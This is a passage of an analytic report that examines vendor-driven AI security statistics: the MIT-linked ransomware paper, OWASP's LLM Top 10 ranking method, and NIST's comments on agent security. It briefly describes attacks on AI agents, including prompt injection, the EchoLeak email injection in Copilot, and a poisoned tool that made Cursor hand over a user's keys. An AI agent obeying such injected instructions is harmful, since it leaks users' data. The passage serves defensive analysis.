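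A university's name can have an even stronger effect. In April 2025 two researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management and two employees of the vendor Safe Security finished a working paper on ransomware, malicious software that criminals use to extort money, typically by locking a victim's files. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) attributed 80.83% of recorded ransomware attacks in 2024 to "threat actors utilizing AI". Its executive summary made the stronger claim that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks."

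The paper labelled eight criminal groups as AI-enabled and counted every attack by those groups, 2,272 in all, without examining whether each attack used AI. On this method, if a group used a chatbot once to polish an email, all its attacks that year could count as AI-enabled.

The total of 2,811 attacks is just as odd, because it exactly matches the number of 2024 attacks that the paper lists for only ten groups: the eight, plus Play and Medusa. The total leaves out attacks by every other ransomware group, so the 80.83% appears to be the eight groups' share of attacks by those ten. The paper's table labels all ten groups "AI associated", so a count based on that label would have given 100%.

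The evidence that the eight groups used AI was also thin. For four of them, which account for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks, the paper cited advisories from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. But *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025) noted that none of the advisories mentioned AI. The paper also reported that AI-generated phishing emails had risen by more than 1,000%, citing a press release from the vendor SlashNext. The release's title gives a 1,265% increase in phishing emails since ChatGPT's launch, without limiting it to emails written by AI.

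MIT Sloan later promoted the paper in a blog post titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence" and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". Rosenquist (2025) repeated the claim in *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks* but linked to the paper, so readers could check it.

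Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who tracks ransomware groups, did check the paper, and in late October he called it "absolutely ridiculous". He objected that it described Emotet as AI-driven, when he said that malware had been gone for years. He also pointed out that Michael Siegel, the lead author, and other MIT academics sat on Safe Security's advisory board, which the paper did not disclose. The paper lists WannaCry, the ransomware worm that Marcus Hutchins stopped in 2017, as an example of an AI-powered attack. Hutchins mocked the paper's methods, as TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reported.

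Beaumont's other argument was weaker. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him as saying that companies that respond to attacks still find the usual causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. This is good evidence about how attackers get in, but some of them could still have used a chatbot to write their emails or code. Still, the study made the claim, so it needed to show that AI was involved.

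MIT took the paper offline by 31 October. It also gave the blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. Siegel told the technology news site The Register that his team was preparing an updated version. He said its main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing and that someone should find a way to measure it. The second point is hard to reconcile with a figure given to two decimal places. AI has since become more common in attacks. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes malware made with the help of generative AI as common by 2026. A count of attacks that used AI might now be high, but researchers would have to examine the attacks to produce it.

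### How one answer becomes $10 billion

Surveys of financial losses have a further weakness, because researchers often scale up the answers of a small sample to a whole country. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, worked out the effect. Suppose 1,000 people answer a survey in a country of 200 million. Each respondent represents 200,000 people, so the researcher multiplies every dollar of reported losses by 200,000. If one person falsely reports losing $50,000, the national estimate rises by:

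$50,000 × 200,000 = $10 billion

Understated losses are unlikely to cancel out overstated ones, because nobody can report a loss below zero and most people have lost nothing. In a 2006 survey of identity theft, the US Federal Trade Commission discarded two of roughly 5,000 responses. Including them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate, tripling it.

Florêncio and Herley's second concern is that victims may be more likely than others to answer a survey. Suppose 200 people in a group of 10,000 are victims of a crime, a true rate of 2%. Half the victims answer the survey, but only a tenth of the others do. The researcher gets 100 replies from victims and 980 from everyone else, and calculates a rate of 9.3%. Florêncio and Herley suspected a bias like this in a 2007 Gartner survey, which put the share of people who fell for phishing at ten times the estimates from other methods. Both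 men worked at Microsoft, so their paper also came from a vendor, but readers can redo the arithmetic.

One wrong answer distorts a percentage like HiddenLayer's less than it distorts an estimate of losses. A false "yes" among 150 people moves the percentage by two-thirds of a point. The percentage can still be biased, because a manager who has just dealt with an AI breach has more reason to answer a survey about AI breaches. The same press release reports an average of 1,689 AI models per company, which a single company reporting 100,000 models would raise by 667. Florêncio and Herley advise readers to discard any such average that comes without a median (the middle answer), and HiddenLayer's release gives none.

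The best-known case of scaling up a survey of companies came from the antivirus company McAfee, which announced in January 2009 that data theft and cybercrime had cost businesses as much as $1 trillion in a year. President Obama used the figure in a speech that May. In 2012, ProPublica reporters Peter Maass and Megha Rajagopalan found that the figure appeared in McAfee's press release but not in the report it promoted. One of the academics who had contributed to the report told them the number had appalled him.

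In March 2009, AT&T's chief security officer gave a US Senate committee another trillion-dollar figure in written testimony, but his was for criminals' revenue, not their victims' losses. Florêncio and Herley compared it with other estimates from the same two years, which went as low as $560 million. Because the estimates differ by a factor of nearly 1,800, politicians can choose one that supports the budget they want.

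### Selection without a false statement

Vendors can also mislead readers with accurate reports if they cover only some attacks. In *A Tale of Two Cybers* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer, Ronald Deibert and Jon Lindsay collected 629 threat reports by commercial security firms and found that 82 (13%) discussed an attack aimed at civil society, such as activists, journalists or charities. Such an attack was the main subject of only 22 reports.

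The count alone could mean that attacks on civil society are rare, so the researchers also traced how firms and independent research centres had reported on particular operations of this kind. They concluded that the firms were neglecting such attacks. They argue that firms write about high-end threats to important victims because the reports also serve as advertising, and few charities can afford the firms' products. Anyone who builds a dataset from such reports will conclude that hackers mostly attack governments and large companies, even if every report is accurate.

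The same thing probably happens with AI. A company that sells scanners for AI models will find and describe a lot of malware in AI models. It has less reason to look for victims who would never buy a scanner.

### What vendor data can support

Florêncio and Herley rejected a common defense of these statistics, that imperfect data are better than none, and wrote that "no faith whatever" could be placed in the surveys they had examined. Their colleague Adam Shostack had co-written a book that called security surveys too flawed to use as evidence, but in Shostack + Friends' *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys* (2011) he tried to make "a small exception". Whether bad data are better than none depends on the use. A manager who believes the 77% figure may move staff from patching ordinary software to protecting AI models, when without it she might have left them where they were more useful.

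Vendors' casework is often better evidence than their surveys. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes a group of attackers that used AI agents to work on ways past security software faster than a human developer could. One well-documented case is enough to show that this happens. Sophos also reported only limited evidence of entirely new types of attack, which is more believable because it does little to help sales.

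Verizon, the telecoms company, collects cases on a larger scale for its yearly *Data Breach Investigations Report*. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* lists the contributors as Verizon's own incident response team, law enforcement, forensic firms, insurers and information-sharing groups. These cases are better evidence than a manager's answer to an undefined question, because many of them come from people who investigate attacks professionally. They can show which methods attackers used most often in the breaches Verizon knows about, which helps a company decide what to check first. They can also suggest a trend if the contributors and definitions stay roughly the same.

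They cannot show how likely a company is to suffer a breach. The same framework includes a question that depends on this information: among financial companies with at least 1,000 employees that suffer AI-enabled attacks, how many have a data breach as a result each year? Answering it requires a count of all such companies that were attacked, including those where the attack failed and nobody called an investigator. The framework cites Verizon's 2026 figures of 3,809 incidents and 1,300 confirmed breaches, of which 50 were at large organisations. With so few, a new contributor that added 25 cases from large clients would raise the count by half, even if crime had not changed.

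Data on breaches alone also can't be used to determine whether a control works, though vendors most often use their data for this purpose. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) describes a study that covers only organisations that had suffered breaches, 602 of them in 2026. IBM's 97% figure therefore doesn't establish that poor access controls lead to AI breaches. If 97% of the organisations that escaped a breach also had poor access controls on their AI systems, the figure would be no evidence that better controls prevent breaches.

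## How OWASP turns practitioner opinion into a ranked list

Opinion can also be checked against records of past incidents, as OWASP tried in 2026 with its Top 10 for LLM Applications, which ranks the security risks of software built on large language models (LLMs). The first two editions relied on practitioners' judgement alone for the ranking. The third combined a vote with data on thousands of incidents, and the two gave sharply different results for the risk at the top of the list.

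### A first draft from ChatGPT

Steve Wilson, who founded the list, describes its origin in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter of his O'Reilly book on LLM security. In spring 2023 he found plenty of research on AI security in general but little organised work on LLMs. He collected papers and blog posts and used ChatGPT to summarise them. Then he gave ChatGPT a few entries from OWASP's list for web applications and asked it to draft a top ten for LLMs in a similar format.

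Wilson sent the result to Jeff Williams, a founder of OWASP who had written the original web list, without telling him that a machine had generated most of it. He wanted to know whether the draft looked novel and worth pursuing, and Williams encouraged him. Williams, the draft's first reviewer, was also Wilson's colleague at the vendor Contrast Security, where Williams was chief technology officer and Wilson was chief product officer.

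The use of ChatGPT probably matters less than it seems, because hundreds of people reworked the draft. The format of ten ranked risks lasted longer, though Wilson had asked for it before anyone had checked whether LLMs have about ten risks or whether those risks can sensibly be ranked.

### Nomination, voting and release

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*, OWASP approved the project in May 2023, and Wilson led a team of 15 core members and more than 100 active contributors. They proposed over 45 vulnerabilities and cut them to ten, which they ranked by considering each one's sophistication and its relevance to how people use LLMs. John Sotiropoulos, a core member who worked at the IT company Kainos, explained that prompt injection came first because users face it whatever model they choose. Insecure plugin design came lower because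 it affects only systems with plugins. This reasoning ranks risks mainly by how many systems have them, which can differ from how often attackers exploit them or how much damage they do.

Wilson described the second edition, dated 2025 but published in November 2024, as the product of brainstorming, voting and feedback from practitioners. OWASP (2024) said it added "system prompt leakage", the exposure of a developer's hidden instructions, because of real exploits and because the community had "highly requested" it. Popular requests are better evidence of what people want to read about than of what will harm them.

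| Risk | What it means | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text in the input hijacks the model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | The system reveals private data | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | The system has more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | Models, data or software from outside contain flaws | 5 | 3 | 4 |
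| Data and model poisoning | An attacker corrupts the model or its data | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | Unlimited use runs up costs or stops the service | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | A person or program acts on a convincing wrong answer | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure | Users extract instructions or tool descriptions that developers meant to hide | – | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | The database that supplies the model with extra text has flaws | – | 8 | 9 |
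| Improper output handling | Software passes the model's output to other programs unchecked | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Several entries had other names or a narrower scope in earlier editions. Misinformation, for example, was called "overreliance" in 2023. That year's list also included insecure plugin design and model theft, which later stopped being separate entries.

In 2023 Wilson and Sotiropoulos expected the ten entries to stay the same, but the order has changed a lot since. Improper output handling fell from second place to last in three years. Advait Patel, who created another OWASP project, told the security vendor ReversingLabs that its latest fall was "a relative move on a crowded list" and did not mean the problem had become less dangerous. OWASP widened the entry in 2026 to cover more kinds of software that might act on a model's output. A developer who works down the list would now reach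 this problem last, though it may be as dangerous as it was in 2023.

OWASP (2026) dates the third edition to 3 August. Eric (2026), a Taiwanese blogger, found in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* that the cover was dated 4 August, and that a week later the PDF listed its publication date as pending. Meanwhile, OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest. A customer and a supplier discussing "the current OWASP list" that week could easily have had different editions in mind.

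OWASP also publishes a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. It first came out on 9 December 2025, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. The LLM list covers models used as components of an application, while the agentic list covers models that act, using tools and memory that lasts between sessions. The lists overlap in practice. Excessive agency is on the LLM list, but it mostly concerns what agents can do, and OWASP refers readers of that entry to the agentic list.

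### Employers, sponsors and a donated standard

Many of the project's leaders work for companies in the security market. By 2026 Wilson had moved to the security company Exabeam as chief AI and product officer. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, reported on a column in which Wilson argued that the hardest problems now lie outside the model. She pointed out that he had co-led the list and also worked for a vendor, and advised reading the column "as both things at once".

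OWASP announced a sponsorship programme in November 2024, explaining that the foundation had limited resources to give the project. The 11 inaugural sponsors all sell security products or services. They include Palo Alto Networks, Snyk, Lakera and HiddenLayer, the source of the 77% figure for AI breaches. OWASP advertised sponsorship as a way for a company to enhance its reputation as a "thought leader" and gain insight into industry trends. Some sponsors supply material as well as money. PromptArmor said it was contributing its own threat intelligence, and Lasso Security said it would "sponsor and contribute".

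OWASP (2026) announced the new list and four more sponsors (F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo) in the same September 2026 press release. The release includes statements from five companies that support the project. One is from Michael Bargury, co-founder of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. He said the high rank of excessive agency "tells enterprises where to start".

OWASP presented an expanded AI Security Solutions Directory in the same release, which sorts the AI security market into areas such as agentic security and red-teaming. Readers can learn about a risk and look for products to address it in OWASP's own material, much as Gartner's clients can with a market guide.

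OWASP also announced in the release that it had accepted, as a donation, the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help companies enforce limits on agents while they run. The head of WitnessAI praised the standard as "an important step". OWASP did not name the donor in the release. The name would let buyers check whether the company that wrote the standard already sells a product that meets it.

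OWASP calls the project "industry-neutral" but does not explain in either announcement what that requires, including whether sponsors' employees can vote or whether someone who drafts an entry must disclose that their employer sells a remedy for it.

Sponsorship alone does not show that sponsors changed the list, and neither announcement contains evidence that any did. The 2026 edition is also hard to explain as a favour to sponsors in general. Several of them sell filters against prompt injection, yet the project's leaders advise readers to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool and to limit what a fooled model can do. Other sponsors sell those limits, so the advice helps some sponsors at the expense of others. OWASP could settle much of the question by publishing the votes broken down by voters' type of employer. If vendors' employees ranked the risks in nearly the same order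 as everyone else, sponsorship would be a minor concern.

### The 2026 method

Wilson told ReversingLabs that 2026 was the first year with enough data to influence the ranking. His team collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Automated classifiers found 6,639 with enough detail to sort by risk. The project weighted the vote at three-quarters and the incident data at one-quarter. Its leaders reasoned that the list is a consensus product, and that one noisy year of data should not outweigh the judgment of hundreds of practitioners.

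The classifiers set aside 1,075 records, or 14%, for lack of detail, which could affect the result if vague records are more common for some risks than for others. Prompt injections may be over-represented among the discarded records, because a company that finds its data on the internet but never works out how an attacker tricked its AI assistant will write a vague report.

A small error rate can also distort the count for a small category. Suppose 100 of the 6,639 incidents were prompt injections, and the classifiers found all of them but also mislabeled 2% of the other 6,539 as prompt injections. That would add about 131 false cases and more than double the count. ReversingLabs' account of the method includes no error rate for the classifiers.

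The ten risks also overlap. Eric describes a diagram in the 2026 edition that arranges them in rings, with the ways into a system in the outer ring, the weaknesses that make an attack worse in the middle ring, and the final harms in the centre. One attack can pass through all three. In the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, for instance, a prompt injection in an email could have led to the disclosure of confidential files. A classifier that assigns each incident to one risk might record this only as disclosure, lowering the count for prompt injection.

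OWASP's own analysts sometimes assign one incident to several risks. Claw Times reports that OWASP's round-up of eight incidents from early 2026 includes a breach of Mexican government agencies by attackers who used Claude to automate parts of their work. The round-up places this breach under excessive agency, sensitive information disclosure and an entry on the agentic list. If the classifiers also assigned an incident to several risks, it would count more than once in the ranking unless the team adjusted for this.

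Some risks ranked similarly in the practitioner vote and the incident record, but only sensitive information disclosure matched fully, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's blog post that quotes the new edition at length. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation was near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record.

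### Which formula gives this order?

The simplest way to combine the vote and the incidents would be a weighted average of ranks, in which a lower number means a higher place. Suppose prompt injection came 1st in the vote and 12th by incidents, while sensitive information disclosure came 2nd in both:

Prompt injection: 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75

Sensitive information disclosure: 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.0

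Sensitive information disclosure would come first, unlike in the published list. Prompt injection ranked outside the top ten by incidents, so its average would be 3.5 at best, if it came 11th. It would have needed to come 4th or better by incidents to beat sensitive information disclosure's average of 2.0.

The same formula fits misinformation well. If it ranked 9th in the vote and 2nd by incidents, its average would be 7.25, close to its published 7th place. Averaging ranks could still put prompt injection first if the risks just below it in the vote had ranked very low by incidents. This is unlikely, because sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, the two risks on which the vote and the incidents reportedly agreed best, took second and third place in the published list.

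An average of scores could produce the published order more easily. Suppose each risk received up to 100 points from the vote and up to 100 from the incidents. If prompt injection got 100 and 5, its weighted score would be 76.25. A rival with 70 from each would rank below it, but one with 80 from each would rank above it. The order would depend on how far prompt injection led the vote. ReversingLabs and Invicti give the weights but neither the formula nor the scores, so their readers cannot reproduce the ranking. The project's leaders said the incident data could move a risk "by a tier", which might mean that they sorted the risks into groups before ordering them.

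It is also unclear whether a formula alone set the ranking. ReversingLabs reports that the balance between vote and data determined every final rank. Invicti writes that prompt injection kept first place mainly because of what OWASP calls a "defense effect", meaning that good defences keep the number of recorded incidents low. That explanation would have played no part in a ranking set by formula alone. If it did keep prompt injection first, someone made an exception to the data for one risk, and readers would need to know whether anyone considered exceptions for the others.

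### Testing the "defense effect"

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's reasoning that because teams work hard to prevent prompt injection, "fewer clean exploits reach a public database", so the public count understates the risk. This could well be true, just as a disease may kill few people only because most are vaccinated against it.

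But a low count can have other causes. The number of recorded incidents depends on how often attackers try, how often they succeed, and how many of their successes someone records. These three invented cases all produce 60 recorded incidents:

| Explanation | Attempts | Share that succeed | Successes | Share on record | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defences | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 6% | 60 |
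| Few attackers | 2,000 | 50% | 1,000 | 6% | 60 |
| Poor records | 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 0.6% | 60 |

Only the top row describes an effect of defences. In the middle row, defences are weak and companies have been lucky that attackers are busy elsewhere. This explanation has some support from Anthropic's remark that most attackers still made more money from phishing and ransomware. The bottom row is also plausible, because the standard catalogue of software flaws was not designed for attacks written in ordinary language. Sotiropoulos said in 2023 that the catalogue would have to evolve to cover them.

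OWASP would need data on attempts and exposure to tell these explanations apart. AI companies and sellers of filters could report how many injection attempts they detect and how many get through, including those they discover later. Researchers could count the applications that read untrusted text and have access to something valuable. They could then compare strongly and weakly defended applications that are otherwise similar and face about the same number of attempts. If defences keep successful attacks rare, attempts should be common everywhere but succeed more often against the weakly defended applications. If attacks on those applications succeeded just as rarely, the explanation would be wrong. Investigators would also have to check a sample of systems for unnoticed attacks, because a company with weak defences may also be bad at detecting break-ins.

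OWASP's account is also hard to reconcile with what its own experts say about the defences. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques were improving faster than models' ability to detect them. Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel of OWASP called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June 2026. The two positions are compatible if current defences stop careless attackers but not skilled ones. The low count would then mainly reflect how few skilled attackers have tried so far, rather than the success of the defences.

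The explanation also makes the ranking hard to disprove. If a high incident count is taken as evidence that a risk is serious, and a low count as evidence that defenders are working hard on it, no count could move prompt injection down the list. Companies also spend heavily on supply-chain security, so the same argument could raise that risk. Incident counts may overstate misinformation, because anyone can spot a chatbot's false answer and report it to a database of AI harms, whereas a stolen password may leave no visible sign that a model was involved.

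Security companies are already repeating the defence effect as fact. Invicti calls the low count "a measure of defensive spend". Citadelo goes further and writes that exploiting prompt injection in live systems is "getting increasingly rare". A low place in a single ranking cannot show a trend, and if attacks were becoming rarer, companies might reasonably spend less on stopping them.

### What practitioners criticise

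Practitioners' criticism is mostly about the advice under each heading. Rich Harang, who works in LLM security and contributed to the first edition but not the second, reviewed the second edition entry by entry in *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*. He thought the entries on prompt injection, output handling and excessive agency were good. However, he found that the entry on sensitive information disclosure recommended homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it. This protects users from a dishonest company that runs the model, but it doesn't stop someone from extracting data by asking the model questions, which was the threat the entry described.

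Harang objected that the data poisoning entry recommended tracking versions of the training data but did not mention controlling who could change it, which he considered the most important safeguard. A company could clean its data, record the new version and pass a check against the list, and the attacker could corrupt the data again the next day. He also argued that misinformation, though worth warning about, is not strictly a security problem. Its high place in the incident record may therefore depend partly on OWASP's decision to count AI harms along with security flaws.

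The third edition is closer to Harang's view on at least one point. He had objected that the name "system prompt leakage" implied that the leak was the danger, when the real mistake was trusting that the prompt would stay secret. OWASP has since renamed the entry and now tells developers to assume that users will discover hidden instructions. It is unclear whether his post prompted the change, but repeated public editions give critics a chance to be heard.

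Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disagrees with excessive agency's rise in OWASP's list. He told ReversingLabs that an agent behaves a little differently every time it runs, so nobody can approve its behaviour in advance. He expects that security teams will respond to OWASP's advice on containing damage by just adding more approval steps. He would rather give agents enough freedom to find and repair their own faults. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login and access software, replied in effect that a company can set an agent's permissions even if it cannot predict the agent's behaviour. An agent that can read only one customer's record cannot leak the whole database, whatever an attacker persuades it to do. Hayes has the stronger argument about data theft, but permissions help less when an agent does harm with access it needs for its job.

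The project's leaders overstate how well the new data supports their advice on containment. According to ReversingLabs, they wrote that they can now back it with evidence instead of asking practitioners to take it on faith. The incident records can show that failures often involve agents with too many permissions, but like IBM's breach data, they cannot show whether a control such as tighter permissions reduces harm. The advice is probably right, but it rests mainly on logic and long experience with ordinary software.

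### A list for awareness

OWASP can reasonably answer much of this criticism by pointing to the initiative's stated aim, which is to identify, document and raise awareness of the most critical risks. The exact order hardly matters for that purpose, because a developer who had never heard of prompt injection benefits from reading about it whether it is ranked first or fourth. Harang accepts this argument and, despite his objections, calls the list's existence "a net good".

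But Wilson wanted the list to do more than raise awareness from the start. He told Infosecurity Magazine in 2023 that he hoped regulators and standards bodies would build on it. The US Department of Health and Human Services had already cited a draft in a security advisory that July. The third edition has an appendix that matches the ten risks to nine other frameworks, including several from NIST and MITRE, and Invicti recommends it to compliance teams. OWASP has also published a crosswalk between its agentic list and AIUC-1, a set of requirements for AI agents. CyberSaint, which sells software for managing security risk, calls the lists "security standards" and says that teams use them to document AI risk for auditors and boards.

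Vendors also use the ranking to explain why customers need their products. Akamai sells a firewall for AI applications. Akamai's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026) says that hidden context exposure has "risen in prominence" and that it is critical to detect attackers who probe a system early, then turns to the firewall. OWASP widened that entry but ranked it one place lower than in 2025.

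These uses require more from the list than raising awareness does. A company that can fund work on only the top five risks would leave out misinformation, which ranks seventh even though it was near the top of the incident record. A different weighting could reverse that decision. OWASP could help such readers by printing each risk's place in the vote and in the incident record next to its final rank. A company that uses a chatbot's answers to make financial decisions could then see why misinformation might deserve more of its budget than seventh place suggests.

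## How vendor material reaches NIST guidelines

OWASP's lists also reach governments. Organisations that wrote to NIST in March 2026 about AI agent security cited them, along with MITRE's ATLAS and NIST's own guidelines. NIST sells no security products, which is one reason its guidelines carry more authority than a vendor's. But its staff learn much of what they know about agents in everyday use from outsiders, many of them vendors. NIST asks the public for information, invites comments on drafts, holds workshops, runs a Slack channel and builds demonstrations with companies' products. Company employees have co-written some of its documents, and NIST can also cite vendors' work in footnotes.

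### Who answered the 2026 request

In January 2026 NIST asked for examples, case studies and recommendations on securing AI agents, particularly from developers, companies that use agents, and security researchers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that more than 930 organisations and individuals replied by the March deadline. Wallsten and Oh Lam, of the Technology Policy Institute, put the number of substantive comments at "over 80". They apparently thought about nine in ten replies added little, but they don't explain how they decided.

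A digest of the comments sent to NIST links to submissions from about 70 organisations. Around 40 are companies, including Google, Amazon, OpenAI, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, and about a dozen are trade associations. Five are university groups, and one, the California Privacy Protection Agency, is a regulator. This balance is partly due to NIST's request for developers' views, and companies that run agents have seen failures that few academics have. JPMorgan Chase and the American Bankers Association also gave NIST the views of buyers. Still, any agreement among the commenters is mostly between companies.

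NIST promised to post every relevant comment unchanged, so anyone can check who asked for what. It did not ask commenters to disclose whether they sold the safeguards they recommended. The lack of disclosure matters little for a company like Okta, whose business is well known, but more for trade associations. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) commented on behalf of companies that build agents, and a reader has to look up its members to know whose interests it represents.

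NIST's questions also affected how much evidence it received. It asked which controls could improve security and how mature they were "in research and in practice". A commenter could reasonably call a control mature because many companies use it, even if nobody has tested whether it works. NIST also asked how a control's effectiveness might vary between systems, but not how much a control had reduced attacks at companies that had adopted it.

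### What NIST said the commenters agreed on

NIST summarised the comments in May 2026 in AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats, that worries about security are a barrier to adoption, and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help organisations share information and promote standards.

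NIST had encouraged some of this agreement by asking what "unique" threats agents face and how far these threats were holding back adoption. A company that sells security for agents has little reason to answer that the threats are familiar and customers aren't worried.

Riggs and colleagues describe AI 800-5 as an overview of the responses. The abstract covers how widely commenters agreed but does not mention grading the evidence behind their answers. Suppose ten companies recommend monitoring agents in real time, but only one has compared monitored agents with unmonitored ones. An overview of opinion would record ten recommendations no matter how many had run that comparison. This is a sensible way to report what an industry thinks, but it becomes a problem if a later guideline cites the agreement as a reason to adopt a control.

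Cybersecurity Dive quotes one commenter, the trade group TechNet, warning that premature mandates "could freeze security approaches in place" before the field had identified the best techniques. TechNet's members have an interest in avoiding mandates, but the evidence does not yet show which techniques are best. The Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association asked for voluntary guidance with examples of how to validate controls, which would help banks choose between vendors' claims.

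According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks to cover agents instead of creating a new one. Amazon, Microsoft and Hitachi all took this view, as did the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a university think tank. Extending the existing frameworks would save companies from complying with two sets of rules, and would suit those that have already invested in compliance.

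### Agent identity and what companies sell

Many commenters wanted NIST to give agents their own identities. An agent often works through an employee's account, so the company's records may not show which of them deleted a file. With its own credentials, an agent could have narrower permissions than the employee, and the company could cut off its access without locking the employee out. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains identity standards, told NIST that credential sharing was the most pressing threat. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* describes two more industry groups that asked for guidance on agent identity.

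Requests on identity and other subjects often matched the commenter's business, including among the smallest commenters. For example, The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026) asks NIST to recognise an agent's behaviour as a separate area of security, and discloses that the organisation is building a credential system for agent safety.

| Commenter | What it sells or makes | What it proposed |
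|---|---|---|
| Okta | Login and access software | Treating agents as "first-class digital identities" |
| GoDaddy | Internet domain names | A naming service that ties each agent to a domain |
| HAI.AI | JACS, a standard for signing agents' messages | Signed communication between agents |
| Elastic | Search and security monitoring software | A security centre that learns agents' normal behaviour and isolates suspicious ones |
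| Docusign | Software for signing and managing contracts | Human checks on decisions such as a $1 million contract renewal |
| Nielsen | Audience data | Labels that show where data came from |
| The Box Commons | Credentials for agent safety | Recognition of behavioural safety as its own area |

Advice that matches what a vendor sells isn't necessarily wrong. GoDaddy knows a lot about domain names and would probably recommend them even if it expected no new sales. Academics also recommended their own work. Princeton CITP, a university technology policy centre, based its comment on its researchers' study of how reliably agents behave. The difference is that the Princeton researchers linked to their paper and a public dashboard, so NIST could look at the measurements.

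Wallsten and Oh Lam list the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI developers, among those who told NIST that agents need at least one fixed safeguard outside the model. Security vendors said the same, but the Forum's advice is more persuasive because its members sell the models and were admitting a limit of their own products. The Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) also concedes that agents remain hard to evaluate for security flaws.

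The case for agent identity is weaker against prompt injection. In Invariant Labs' experiment, a poisoned tool made Cursor, a genuine agent working for a genuine user, hand over the user's keys. A verified identity would have helped investigators trace the theft but would not have prevented it. Narrower permissions might have prevented it if they had kept the agent away from the keys. Commenters usually asked for identity and narrow permissions together, so a buyer could easily pay for identity alone and assume it provides the protection that narrow permissions do.

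NIST is also planning a demonstration of agent identity. In the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), Harold Booth and three NIST colleagues asked organisations what "current or roadmap technology" they have to support agents, and what support they see for the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic created. In *Shaping the future of AI security*, a law firm's guide to the paper, Brennan, Milner and colleagues explain that NIST would build the demonstration in its laboratories with commercially available technology.

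Involving vendors makes sense for a NIST project meant to help companies that will buy their products. It also gives vendors more than submitting a comment does, because their products may become part of NIST's worked example. A demonstration can show that an agent from one company can log in to another company's software with the right permissions. To show that the identity controls reduce attacks, NIST would also have to attack the system with and without them.

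### Can one company capture the standard?

Economists call it "regulatory capture" when companies bend rules to suit themselves. Wallsten and Oh Lam argue that capture isn't currently a major danger in agent security, because the market is fragmented. The companies that filed comments make models, cloud platforms, identity software, monitoring tools and sandboxes. Wallsten and Oh Lam think no layer is concentrated enough for one company's preferences to define the whole framework.

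Wallsten and Oh Lam see a greater danger in the choice of a technical design. Suppose NIST adopted GoDaddy's idea of tying agents to domain names. Every company with an agent would then need a domain for it, and a rival that identifies agents in some other way would have to adapt its product or persuade customers to ignore NIST. The company whose design NIST adopted would keep its advantage even if a better design appeared later. Wallsten and Oh Lam found only one commenter, the small developers' association ACT, that directly raised the effect on competition. TechNet raised it indirectly by asking for identity systems that work together, so that new companies aren't locked out.

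The institute's first point is open to question. At least one layer is fairly concentrated, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold most of the cloud market. Even in a fragmented market, if sellers of identity, monitoring and sandboxing software each ask NIST to recommend their own layer, none of them gains by arguing against the others. The result could be a long list of controls that favours no single vendor but costs buyers more than necessary. Few commenters have a reason to tell a small company that can afford only two controls which two prevent the most attacks.

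The second point is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith. NIST could choose the best design available in 2026 and still give its owner a lasting advantage. NIST could reduce the problem by specifying what an identity system must achieve, such as cutting off a stolen credential within a minute, without prescribing a design.

The institute has its own interests, since technology companies have helped fund it, including Google, which also filed a comment. The institute's warning about chosen designs could apply to Google as much as to anyone, but its argument that capture is unlikely is more convenient for large companies.

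### The control overlays

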